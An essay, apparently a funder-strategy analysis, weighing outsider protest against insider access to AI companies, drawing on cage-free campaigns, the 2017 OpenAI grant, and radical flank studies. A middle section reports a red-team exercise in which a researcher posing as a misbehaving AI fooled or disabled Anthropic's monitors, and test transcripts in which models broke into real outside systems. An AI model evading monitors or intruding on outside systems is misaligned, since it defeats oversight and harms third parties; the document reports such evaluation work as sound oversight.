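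The mix has included street protest, but there is no sign that it includes open rescue, in which activists openly enter a farm or laboratory and remove animals. Open Philanthropy does not seem to have published a rule about this. When asked in 2021 about protest groups such as Direct Action Everywhere, Bollard saw much value in a bigger grassroots movement but worried that provocative tactics might alienate more people than they attract, and was unsure how to balance the two.

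Supporters of open rescue think the tactic is improving. *You Can Just Rescue Animals*, by an activist who took part in a rescue at Ridglan Farms, a beagle breeder in Wisconsin, argues that it should be one of the movement's main tactics. In a discussion under *MHR's quick takes*, another participant argued that the rescue was legal on grounds of necessity, like breaking a car window to save a dog on a hot day, though a foundation's lawyers would probably not want to rely on that argument.

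Bollard's disagreement with Wayne Hsiung, who founded Direct Action Everywhere, is partly about how soon factory farming will end. About a decade ago, Hsiung sent him a plan for ending it in 25 years. Bollard replied that if he thought the plan's milestones were realistic, his own work would look much more like Hsiung's, since cage-free pledges with ten-year deadlines make little sense if the industry is about to disappear. But he expects factory farming to outlast him, so he prefers gains he can count along the way.

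### Did one funder narrow the movement?

Before the first grants, fewer than seven American advocates worked full-time on battery cages, with a combined budget of less than $1 million a year. Bollard attributed this to advocates' and donors' dislike of incremental reform. Open Philanthropy was then adding a neglected tactic to the movement, so the complaint that it narrowed the movement applies better to the years since.

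In 2024 an activist posting as YvesBon objected that the program funded no groups working to change how the culture sees animals. Another, Aidan Kankyoku, asked whether it allowed for the fact that social change often comes in sudden leaps. Bollard agreed that he was probably missing work that could lead to such leaps, but said he found it hard to identify. He also doubted that anyone knew how to change culture on a large scale, and thought it easier to expand something that works than to hope for something untested. That is reasonable for any single grant, but if the funder of half the evidence-based work waits for a track record, somebody else has to fund new approaches until they have one.

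Bollard had also rejected the idea that the movement was too consolidated, noting that its five biggest groups spent about $50 million of roughly $180 million in 2019. That answers the complaint that a few large charities dominate, but many charities can still depend on one funder. He named "over-reliance on one big funder" among the movement's main challenges, and said groups that get most of their money from Open Philanthropy are often afraid to invest in long-term growth. When former staff of one large grantee publicly accused its leaders of mistreating employees, he said he cuts off such groups only as a last resort, because doing so usually causes layoffs and gives up any leverage for reform. He limits how much of a group's budget he will provide and pays two organizations to recruit other donors.

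Narrowing the campaigns' demands helped. For the first time, most of the major groups agreed to campaign on a single issue, so companies no longer faced several different demands at once. The groups still used different tactics.

### AI companies as targets

The campaigns mostly targeted companies that buy eggs rather than those that produce them. A grocer sells thousands of products, so changing its egg supplier barely changes its business. An AI company that stopped training more powerful models would give up its main product while its rivals carried on. That demand resembles the one for slower-growing chickens but would be far more expensive to meet. Other demands would cost AI companies less, such as publishing a safety policy by a certain date, protecting employees who report dangers, or giving outside testers a fixed period with a model before release. If the food campaigns are any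 guide, pressure has a fair chance of winning these demands but little chance of winning a pause.

Outsiders can also check whether a hen is in a cage. Auditors visit farms every year, and the government counts cage-free hens every month. An AI company could much more easily break a promise to test a model "thoroughly" while appearing to keep it, and the people best placed to notice may need the company's permission to examine the model. A campaign would have to choose demands that outsiders can verify without such access, such as publishing a test report before releasing the model.

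None of Open Philanthropy's other grants would have suffered if Safeway came to hate Mercy For Animals, because none depended on the company's goodwill. By contrast, some of Redwood Research's work depends on OpenAI's cooperation, so a funder that supports both Redwood and a campaign against OpenAI puts that work at risk. The damage that outsider grants do to insider work (s in the earlier worked example) was probably close to zero for the egg campaigns, but it could be well above zero for AI safety. The food campaigns offer some reassurance, since companies kept working with groups that had protested outside their stores. But those companies knew exactly what would end the protests. A campaign against an AI company as such, with no demand that the company could meet, gives it no reason to keep talking.

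A campaign modeled more closely on the egg campaigns would pressure the AI companies' customers. Universities, banks and government agencies could refuse to buy models that no outsider has tested. Animal advocates also began with universities. Nobody knows whether enough customers would care, and the method is slow. The cage-free victories of 2015 and 2016 followed a decade of campus campaigns and corporate outreach, and many of the pledges gave companies until 2025 or later to comply.

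## The 2017 grant to OpenAI and the value of insider relationships

In the same years that it funded protests against grocers, Open Philanthropy took nearly the opposite approach with an AI company. In March 2017 it announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI, and its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board.

The argument for insider relationships is that a company tells people it trusts things outsiders can't see, such as which tests its models failed and what its managers are still arguing about. Some of these people can also change the managers' minds before the company commits to a decision. That trust takes years to build, and a single executive can end it quickly. Insiders can also lose it through no fault of their own, as Redwood Research might if Coefficient Giving paid for a campaign against OpenAI.

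Whether to fund a campaign that could end an insider relationship depends on how much good each does, how likely the campaign is to end the relationship, and how long the relationship would take to rebuild. Suppose the relationship does 10 units of good a year and would take three years to rebuild, so ending it loses 30 units of good. A campaign that does 4 units of good a year is then worth funding only if its chance of ending the relationship is below 13 percent a year. If the relationship does only 2 units of good a year, the same campaign is worth funding even at a 60 percent chance. So a funder that wants to protect its access should first ask what that access has achieved, and the OpenAI grant has a long record to examine.

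### What Open Philanthropy paid for

OpenAI, then still purely a nonprofit, had asked about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy (2017) proposed a partnership instead. It would give $10 million a year in general support for three years, and Karnofsky and one other director would oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to argue for research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), analysis of future policy problems, and good basic research. Open Philanthropy thought the money alone would probably do some good, but wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership". Its program officer, Dewey (2017), also stressed in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* that the grant was not just money for a group to carry on as before.

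Open Philanthropy wanted close relationships with organizations trying to build transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect on the world at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, best fit that description. Dewey put the chance of such AI by 2036 at more than 10 percent. If it came early, Open Philanthropy thought OpenAI was fairly likely to have far more influence than any group working only on safety. It also doubted that anyone could plan ten years ahead, and expected a close relationship to prepare it for more situations than any single line of research would.

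The forecast about OpenAI, made more than five years before ChatGPT, was very good. But picking the right company doesn't show that a seat on its board was worth having.

The grant was eight times as large as the $3.75 million that Open Philanthropy gave to one of the oldest AI safety groups, also over three years (*Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*, 2017). It was still a small part of OpenAI's funding, which Open Philanthropy considered an advantage because it disliked supplying too much of any group's budget. But the small share also limited Open Philanthropy's influence, because OpenAI could do without the money, whereas a small safety group might not survive losing its support.

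Open Philanthropy also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisors and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. OpenAI staff reviewed the announcement before publication. Open Philanthropy deserves credit for publishing all this, and it did consult other AI labs and safety groups. But it described OpenAI's leaders as "highly value-aligned" with itself, and two of the people best placed to challenge that judgment worked for those leaders.

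### Hoffman's objection

Some people thought the board seat was cheap, since $30 million was 3 percent of the $1 billion that OpenAI's backers had pledged. The blogger Benjamin Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that the low price was a bad sign. If OpenAI hardly needed the money, it was getting something else, which he thought was Open Philanthropy's endorsement. He worried that people deciding a year later where to put their resources would see OpenAI among Open Philanthropy's safety grants, hear no clear criticism from the other grantees, and conclude that everyone worried about AI approved of OpenAI.

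Hoffman thought such approval would do harm. In *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, he argued that a lab with a comfortable lead, as DeepMind then seemed to have, can stop to check its work when it nears something dangerous, but may skip steps if a rival is close behind. OpenAI had become that rival, and publishing its research made it easier for others to catch up too.

Commenters objected that Google Brain and Facebook's laboratory were already in the field. One argued that DeepMind had done far more to start a race when its AlphaGo beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go. Another thought people would take safety more seriously if they heard about it from a laboratory that also did leading research. A commenter on the board seat post asked for evidence that OpenAI, with its famous founders, needed Open Philanthropy's approval.

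Hoffman answered that either the money made a real difference to OpenAI, in which case Open Philanthropy had enlarged a dangerous project, or it didn't, in which case OpenAI's benefit from the deal was Open Philanthropy's endorsement. He accepted that OpenAI might instead have valued Karnofsky's advice, but pointed out that people can give advice without becoming donors and directors.

People still disagree about the first half of the dilemma. A defender of the grant later argued that without it, OpenAI would have raised money and set up its for-profit arm somewhat before 2019. Critics replied that OpenAI might have had to accept worse terms, which could have slowed it down.

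Hoffman's general worry about OpenAI looks more justified now than it did in 2017. Silicon UK credits OpenAI with triggering "a massive investment gold rush" when it released ChatGPT. But this supports his view of the company more than his view of the grant. To show that the endorsement mattered, he would have needed to name researchers or donors who chose OpenAI because of it, and he didn't.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

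Karnofsky left the board in 2021, citing a possible conflict of interest because Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, had helped start Anthropic. Helen Toner, who had earlier worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the same year. She plausibly inherited his seat, as many people assume, but Open Philanthropy had announced only that Karnofsky would join, and he later described the arrangement as a seat for a few years.

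On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. The board had six members, including Altman, and four voted to remove him, so Toner's vote was necessary. Gizmodo's *The Old OpenAI Board* quotes her as saying the decision was about "the board's ability to effectively supervise the company".

The nonprofit's directors formally controlled the for-profit arm, and Microsoft had no vote despite having put in billions of dollars. But nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Microsoft offered them jobs, and within five days the directors agreed to take Altman back. Toner and another director, Tasha McCauley, lost their seats, and Microsoft gained a nonvoting observer on the board. Fortune (2024) puts the number of safety-focused directors who left at three.

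The seat gave Karnofsky a vote and regular chances to make OpenAI's leaders spend time on safety. If Toner's seat did come from his, it also provided one of the four votes that dismissed the chief executive. But the directors had nobody to stand by them afterward. Like the environmental groups in 2010, they had a position inside but no one ready to apply pressure from outside.

Several other effects that people attribute to the grant are conjecture. Nobody can say how much it sped OpenAI up, if at all. By one secondhand account, the board seat led to improvements that confidentiality agreements keep secret. This may well be true, since directors often do their most useful work in private, but other funders can't learn from improvements they don't know about. The later departures of safety researchers can't all be blamed on the grant either. One of those researchers, Daniel Kokotajlo, told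 Fortune that his concerns about OpenAI's culture began before the dismissal, although the change of directors contributed to his decision to leave.

In 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, announced that Paul Christiano was joining its board. OpenAI might have chosen him even without the 2017 partnership, because he was working there when Open Philanthropy made the grant and had his own reputation as a safety researcher.

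Open Philanthropy had planned to ask, after three years, whether its involvement was "tangibly helping" OpenAI become a positive force for safety. On the public evidence, this involvement may have helped for a while, but the influence failed when the directors tried to use it against the chief executive.

### What evaluators found inside Anthropic

The best recent evidence for the value of insider access comes from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed little risk of causing a catastrophe by acting against human intentions. They worked from the internal version of the report, which includes examples that Anthropic withheld from the public. Their best guess was that the claim was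 right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. The withheld examples also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Another private version differed from the public one on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The company told the public that the speedup was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early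 warning threshold.

Access can also improve a company's own checks. Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for cases in which its models had broken into real outside systems, and found three. While assembling transcripts to share with METR, it noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth break-in (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026).

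METR (2026) also describes sending a researcher to work inside Anthropic for weeks and act as a misbehaving AI. The researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. But monitors that could also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the attempt almost immediately, so METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do the same.

Outsiders can check more of this than of anything Karnofsky did on OpenAI's board, mostly because evaluators publish their findings, while board work is usually confidential. METR has also been willing to embarrass its host. *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported the conclusion, in an earlier report, that the risk was very low. At the time, METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version of that report.

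These findings show that access can be valuable, regardless of who funds it. In 2026, METR announced new funding for projects including risk assessments and investigations of AI incidents. But without evidence that Coefficient Giving supplied the money, there is no basis for counting the findings as a return on its grants.

### How companies limit access

Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the October review or redact any part of it. It did neither, and the reviewers kept their conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) rested on much wider access, but in November Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and say that redactions had affected the evidence, but readers cannot check the redacted evidence for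 themselves.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that this is a serious limit. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and researchers can't develop safety standards from judgments whose basis they can't examine. A trusted evaluator can say that today's risk seems low, but can't easily help other scientists learn to assess it themselves.

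Gyges (2026) goes further, arguing in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Anthropic had promised in September to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared them to the supervisors regulators place in banks. Gyges objects that Anthropic can withdraw this access at any time. METR's staff also have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, as METR disclosed, and share a research center with some of them. Gyges says an accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have to step aside. The same standard would have ruled out Karnofsky's arrangement with OpenAI.

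Gyges is right that METR has no power over Anthropic, but their social ties have not stopped METR from criticizing the company. In its October review, METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The greater danger for a funder is that donors and officials will treat an evaluator's presence as proof of safety.

A company can also restrict access by disciplining the employees who provide it. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for violating policies on sensitive information. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Korbak was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working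 with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. The researchers' letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything.

OpenAI disputes their account. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no details of what the three had done. Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that OpenAI had also fired two researchers over alleged leaks in 2024, both of whom had worked on safety. A company has to protect its secrets, and outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI was fair in either case. But the three researchers feared that how OpenAI had talked about their dismissals would discourage open disagreement about safety. That could happen even if OpenAI is right about the facts, because employees who don't know what they're allowed to say will tell evaluators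 less.

Neither side blamed a protest group or a funder's other grants, and the same is true of the loss of the board seats in 2023 and Anthropic's redactions. In all three cases, the company restricted insiders because of what they did or knew. A funder that gives up outsider grants to protect its access therefore removes one risk to that access but not these others.

### Whether outside pressure helps insiders

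Some people claim that outside pressure makes companies more willing to deal with insiders. An executive who expects a public fight has a reason to accept a quieter offer. Many food companies accepted such offers when advocates showed them plans for a public campaign.

OpenAI's restructuring is some evidence that outside pressure works. After Altman's return, the company planned to take control of the business away from the nonprofit. Critics objected publicly, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware wanted to be convinced that the deal was fair to the nonprofit. In 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. The board that Christiano joined is therefore still worth sitting on, and outsiders probably deserve much of the credit. But attorneys general can go to court to stop a deal, so this is better evidence for pressure that can end in legal action than for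 pressure in general.

Harsh criticism also doesn't always end a conversation. In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, publicly listed nine things that he thought showed Anthropic falling short of its principles, including a draft bill that would have overridden parts of state law. In a long reply, reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei wrote that something would be wrong if companies of Anthropic's size weren't "harshly criticized basically every day". He conceded some mistakes and defended the company's overall record. This is mildly reassuring about one executive, but a courteous reply takes little effort. It doesn't show that Anthropic gave any evaluator better terms because of Calvin, or that it would be as patient with people blocking its doors.

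Better evidence would come from records of what insiders asked for and when. Suppose evaluators ask several AI companies for the same access. Pressure helps if companies facing campaigns agree sooner, or redact less, than similar companies that nobody is campaigning against, and it hurts if they narrow the terms once a campaign starts. The strongest evidence would be a request that a company had refused for a year and granted soon after a campaign began, without a new law or scandal to explain the change. Executives' statements would count for much less, since a company has good reason to tell funders that pressure backfires whether or not it does. Experiments on radical groups mostly measure public opinion, so they can't show how a company will treat an evaluator.

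Testing for harm by association requires a separate comparison between evaluators who share a funder with the campaigners and evaluators who don't. If only those who share the funder lose access, somebody else should pay for the campaign. If both groups lose access equally, the company is reacting to the campaign itself, and Coefficient Giving would protect little by withholding its money. If both groups gain access, Coefficient Giving should want the campaign to exist but needs to fund it only when nobody else will.

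There are too few leading AI companies for a clean statistical test, and campaigners will tend to target the companies that already behave worst. A funder could still learn a good deal by asking its grantees to record each request for access, the company's answer, and any campaign under way at the time. Grantees would need to start keeping these records before the funder makes its first campaign grant, to provide a baseline.

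## Experiments on whether disruptive groups help or hurt moderate ones

Whether a funder of insider work should also pay for blockades depends partly on how blockades affect that work. In the earlier example, splitting the money stopped being worthwhile once outsider grants made insider work about 25 percent less effective. If blockades made insiders more effective, a funder might pay for one even if it achieved nothing by itself. Sociologists study part of this influence as the radical flank effect, a change in support for a movement's moderate groups caused by the presence of its radical ones. The effect is positive if radicals make moderates look reasonable, and negative if people judge the whole movement by its most disliked members.

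### Donations to the civil rights movement

The sociologist Herbert Haines coined the term "radical flank effect" in the 1980s. Many people believed that militant Black groups had set off a white backlash against the moderate ones. Haines tested this by tracing the outside income of seven organizations from 1952 to 1970, ranging from the moderate National Urban League to the radical Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee. The moderates' income generally rose from 1957 on, and the two most radical groups lost income after 1965. Haines concluded that the radicals had helped to increase the moderates' income. *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions* (Morgan, 1990) reviews the book that grew out of this work.

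Morgan pointed out that 46 percent of the income figures were estimated or missing. Haines also gave much of the credit to the Black Panthers and the Black Muslims, but neither was among the seven organizations. More seriously, he had no similar movement without radicals for comparison. Donors may have given more because civil rights was in the news every week, and moderates also drew that coverage. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Organizational Issues* (2014), a set of lecture slides, summarizes a later study by Jenkins and Eckert, who found that protest came before the outside money and that funding fell after 1973, once disruption had declined. This pattern fits Haines's account, but it could also occur if donors were simply responding to news coverage.

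Even if Haines was right that disruptive groups bring moderate ones more money, that benefit matters less to a dominant funder than to anyone else, because a funder like Coefficient Giving can give moderate groups more money directly.

### Radical tactics and radical aims

Experiments can solve the comparison problem. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, first asked 1,116 Americans, split equally among Republicans, Democrats and independents, to read about an invented animal rights group. Some read that it held peaceful marches and teach-ins, and others that its members blocked traffic, poured blood on streets and meat trucks, and in some cases advocated violence against farmers. The researchers separately varied the group's aim between better conditions on farms and an end to all use of animals. Everyone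 then read the same description of a second, moderate group and rated it.

A second experiment, with 1,656 people, did the same for climate groups. This time the radical group damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at their employees' cars. The table gives average support for the moderate group, on a 7-point scale in the animal rights experiment and a 100-point scale in the climate one.

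| What the other group wanted | Other group peaceful | Other group radical in tactics | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal rights: better farm conditions | 4.90 | 5.32 | +0.42 |
| Animal rights: no use of animals | 5.12 | 5.17 | +0.05 |
| Climate: phase-out over 15 years | 68.4 | 73.5 | +5.1 |
| Climate: no fossil fuels within a year | 70.2 | 72.8 | +2.6 |

In both experiments, radical tactics by one group raised support for the moderate group by about a seventh of a standard deviation, a small effect. Radical aims made no reliable difference to support. The gain from radical tactics looked smaller when the radical group also had radical aims, but that could be chance. The radical groups lost support, while support for the broader cause did not change.

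Simpson and colleagues attribute the result to contrast. After reading about stone-throwing, people rated the moderate climate group's tactics as less radical (15 out of 100 instead of 19), identified with it more and supported it more. But the researchers measured these steps without manipulating them, so the order of cause and effect is partly an assumption. They also acknowledge that their design favors contrast, since people read about one group right after the other. Someone who meets an AI safety lobbyist three months after hearing about a blockade may remember only that AI safety advocates use blockades.

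These results give little support to the idea that a bold demand makes other groups' demands look modest. The effect depended on tactics rather than aims, and a group that lawfully campaigns for a pause in AI development has a radical aim but moderate tactics. The tactics tested were also more extreme than anything a foundation is likely to fund, so a nonviolent blockade may produce less contrast with moderate groups.

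Support for the moderate group rose by roughly 5 percent in each experiment. On the generous assumption that this makes insiders 5 percent more effective, the best split in the worked example would succeed 22.4 percent of the time instead of 21.6 percent. A 5 percent chance that companies and officials respond by ending all cooperation would cancel that gain.

### The motorway blockade

Just Stop Oil was a British group that wanted the government to stop licensing new oil, gas and coal projects. For five days in November 2022, its members stopped traffic on the M25, the motorway around London, by climbing onto gantries above it. *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) describes a survey of the same 1,415 people before and after the protests. An earlier account of the survey, Social Change Lab's *Radical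 tactics can increase support for more moderate*, reports that the share who supported Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 percent. People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil grew more tended to warm more to Friends of the Earth.

The UN climate summit COP27 took place at the same time. People who followed climate news that fortnight would have heard more about Just Stop Oil, and the summit might have made them warm to Friends of the Earth. Social Change Lab responds that the summit should also have increased these people's support for climate policies, but that greater awareness of Just Stop Oil was not associated with greater support for them. This is reasonable, though people can warm to a familiar charity without changing their minds about policy.

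The effect also appears very small in the survey's figures. Average awareness of Just Stop Oil rose by 0.21 points, and each extra point of awareness was associated with 0.09 points more support for Friends of the Earth. Multiplying these, and taking the figures at face value, the blockade explains about 0.02 of the 0.06-point rise in support.

Social Change Lab also saw signs that the blockade divided people. As people heard more about Just Stop Oil, those who already disliked Friends of the Earth seemed to become slightly less supportive of climate policy, and those who liked it slightly more supportive, but the change over the two weeks was too weak to be sure of. An earlier Just Stop Oil campaign against oil depots had shown no such harm, perhaps because it inconvenienced fewer members of the public. If that explanation is right, blocking the door of an AI company should annoy voters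 less than blocking a motorway, though it would annoy the company's staff more.

### Studies that found harm

*The Activist's Dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) is the usual source for the claim that extreme protest backfires. An earlier version, *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements*, reports three experiments on animal rights, Black Lives Matter and anti-Trump protests. Tactics such as blocking traffic, damaging property and using inflammatory language won publicity but made people identify less with the movement and support its cause less.

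Two of the three researchers, Feinberg and Willer, also worked on the 2022 experiments that found a benefit for moderates. The two findings are compatible, because a protest can make people dislike the protesters and still think better of a more moderate group. The studies do conflict on whether the protest harms the cause itself, since the 2022 experiments found no such harm.

*Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* describes the largest of these experiments, which found that extreme actions damaged the cause and found no benefit for moderates. The study used a representative sample of 8,001 French citizens and was preregistered, meaning that the researchers committed to their analysis in advance. Participants learned about a peaceful march, the occupation of an office building, a blockade of public transportation or damage to infrastructure, while a control group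 learned about none of them. The extreme actions reduced support for the activists, willingness to join the climate movement and support for policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies, and the reductions were greater for more extreme actions.

If the researchers divided the sample evenly, about 1,600 people read each version. A study that large would almost always detect an effect of the size that Simpson and colleagues found, so chance is unlikely to explain why it found no benefit for moderates. The French descriptions may have drawn a weaker contrast between the groups, or the benefit may appear only in some countries.

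The results of smaller studies fall in between. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) covers experiments with 178 Australian students and 511 Britons, in which disruptive protests alienated people from the activists but did not reduce support for the wider climate movement. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues gave people invented newspaper articles about a British campaign over university catering and an American one against fracking. In the British experiment, a radical flank increased support for the moderates. In the American one, it only reduced support for the radicals, and people who sympathized with the cause reacted more strongly to the choice of tactics.

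The experiments suggest that disruption helps moderate groups slightly or not at all, and that it sometimes reduces support for the cause. They give a funder little reason to pay for a blockade to help moderates, and little reason to fear its effect on public opinion, since no experiment showed moderates losing anything close to a quarter of their support.

### How long the effect lasts

Most experiments measure people's first reaction to an unfamiliar group. *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes* (Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues, 2026) instead followed German news coverage of two real groups over several years. Fridays for Future mostly held authorized demonstrations, while Last Generation blocked roads and committed vandalism. The researchers used a language model to classify 2,376 articles and 225,121 reader comments by their attitude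 to Fridays for Future, and checked samples against human ratings.

For every ten articles about Last Generation in the previous 30 days, the odds of a more favorable reader comment about the more moderate Fridays for Future rose by 7 percent in left-leaning outlets and fell by 5 percent in right-leaning ones. News articles also became relatively more favorable to Fridays for Future, but only because coverage of Fridays for Future itself seemed to reduce journalists' goodwill, while coverage of Last Generation did not.

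The benefit did not last. Over the whole period, the odds of a favorable comment in left-leaning outlets rose by 14 percent for every 100 articles about Fridays for Future and by 7 percent for every 100 about Last Generation. People who comment on news sites are not typical voters, and other events could have moved their opinions. Still, a division between left and right would especially harm AI safety, which needs votes from both American parties. Simpson and colleagues found no difference between Republicans and Democrats, but they asked about invented groups that no politician had attacked.

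### Violence and threats

Several of these studies mix nonviolent disruption with violence, and a funder should keep the two apart. In *Do Contemporaneous Armed Challenges Affect the Outcomes of Mass Nonviolent Campaigns?*, Chenoweth and Schock (2015) examined 106 mostly nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006, most of which aimed to bring down a government or end an occupation. Campaigns with an armed group fighting for the same cause did not succeed more often than those without one, and they tended to attract fewer participants, which lowered their chances. Regulating AI companies is very different from overthrowing a dictator, but in either case people who would join a peaceful march may well stay home if they expect violence.

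In November 2025, OpenAI told employees in its San Francisco offices to stay inside after an alleged threat from a man previously associated with Stop AI, a group that had blocked the company's doors. Stop AI said it was committed to nonviolence. Such a threat probably has little effect on public opinion, because most voters never hear of it. But the employees who had to stay inside did hear of it, and insider groups may need to persuade some of them.

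### When people connect the groups

The contrast works only if people see the moderates and radicals as separate groups. Simpson and colleagues expected the benefit to shrink, and possibly turn into harm, if opponents convinced the public that the two were one organization or close allies. Even in their second experiment, they found signs that some of the dislike for the radicals spread to the moderates, although other effects outweighed it.

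*Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) describes how British ministers and newspapers tied Just Stop Oil to the Labour Party in 2023, when Labour also opposed new oil and gas licenses. One minister called Labour the "political wing of Just Stop Oil". The press emphasized that Dale Vince, a green energy businessman, had given money to both. Labour's leaders responded by distancing themselves from the group and calling it "pathetic".

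Between May and July 2023, public opinion turned against a ban on new licenses, mostly among Conservative voters. Berglund and colleagues doubt that Just Stop Oil itself caused this, and think the government's arguments about energy security were a more likely cause. In a small survey that July, 83 percent of 250 people had heard of the group, but only 17 could say roughly what it wanted. By February 2025 more people again supported the ban than opposed it, and Labour, by then in power, kept to its policy.

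The shared donor gave Labour's opponents a good line of attack but did the party no measurable lasting damage. A small AI safety nonprofit might suffer more, because a senator's aide may know nothing about it except that its main funder also pays for blockades. British voters had known Labour for a century and had plenty of other reasons to like or dislike it.

Even close observers can have trouble telling AI groups apart. PauseAI, a network of volunteer groups that wants an international pause in developing the most powerful AI, is separate from PauseAI US and has different leaders. When PauseAI asked for donations in 2026, a commenter objected that nobody could evaluate PauseAI without also considering what PauseAI US had done. PauseAI acknowledged that the similar names were confusing.

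Disruptive climate groups have partly avoided the problem of sharing a funder with moderate groups by raising money elsewhere, including from the Climate Emergency Fund, an American organization that specializes in funding them. A similar fund for AI could pay for blockades without tying them to Coefficient Giving's insider grantees.

### PauseAI's case for a movement

PauseAI bases its own case on the need for public pressure rather than on contrast. It argues that policy experts already brief politicians well, but that the politicians they convince still do nothing because no voters are asking them to act. Saskia Bricmont, a Belgian Green member of the European Parliament, told PauseAI that she agreed with it but needed more public support. PauseAI wants to build that support by training volunteers who recruit and train others, so that the public is already organized when a shocking event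 makes politicians willing to act.

The activist Bill Moyer thought successful movements need ordinary citizens, organizers, reformers inside institutions, and rebels. PauseAI uses this scheme and considers itself an organizer. It holds marches to show how many people care, and avoids civil disobedience partly because a reputation for rebellion would damage its credibility. Its rules allow it to expel a national group that breaks its code of conduct, and it promises to publicly disown anyone who advocates violence. It thinks it could reverse the damage from being linked to violence only if it acted quickly.

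By mid-2026 PauseAI had operated in more than 15 countries on less than $600,000 in total since 2023. Coefficient Giving's November 2025 grant to Redwood Research was at least 60 times that amount. PauseAI said its money would run out in October and asked for $300,000 a year to survive, or about $1 million to grow as planned. It cites thousands of emails to representatives in 14 countries, a conference at the European Parliament that eight members attended, and a February 2026 march of about 300 people in London, which it calls the largest AI safety protest up to then.

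These are respectable results for so little money, but they measure activity, not influence. Three hundred marchers are too few to frighten a government, and one sympathetic politician's remark is weak evidence that public pressure is what's missing. The general idea has better support in research that Berglund and colleagues cite on American environmental, antinuclear and peace movements. Protest in those movements rarely changed policy without favorable public opinion and political allies, but could contribute when it had both. PauseAI's argument therefore looks strongest where insiders have already won over some officials, and there the two kinds of work would help each other.

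A funder can test whether PauseAI's email campaigns influence representatives without settling the argument about radical flanks. PauseAI's software lets supporters email their representatives and counts how many do. If PauseAI ran a campaign in randomly chosen districts, the funder could compare how many representatives there and in the other districts later agreed to a meeting or signed a statement. The grant would cost little, and since PauseAI's tactics are moderate, the research gives little reason to expect much harm to insiders. The bigger risk is that people will confuse PauseAI with groups that block doors.

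### Company staff and officials

Insider groups have to persuade perhaps a few thousand people, and hardly any of the research is about those people. The officials among them depend on public opinion, so a small change in how voters see moderate groups should affect them too, but more weakly. Officials also react to disruption directly. Haines argued that moderate organizations got what they had long demanded in the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Voting Rights Act of 1965 because officials facing a racial crisis preferred moderate demands to radical ones. Chenoweth and Schock also mention earlier research in which moderates won over political elites by distancing themselves from radicals. Such cases suggest that contrast with radicals can make people in power more receptive to moderates, but scholars have tended to pick movements that eventually won something.

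Just Stop Oil's effect on British officials was mixed. Newspaper articles mentioning oil and gas licenses rose from 106 in March 2023 to 1,304 in August, roughly following coverage of the group, and both main parties had to take a position. Ministers also cited the group's actions to justify tougher laws against protest. In a 2023 survey, only 29 percent of respondents favored prison for nonviolent disruption such as blocking a road, so officials went further than the public wanted. An insider group that depends on officials' goodwill could suffer even if voters don't change their views.

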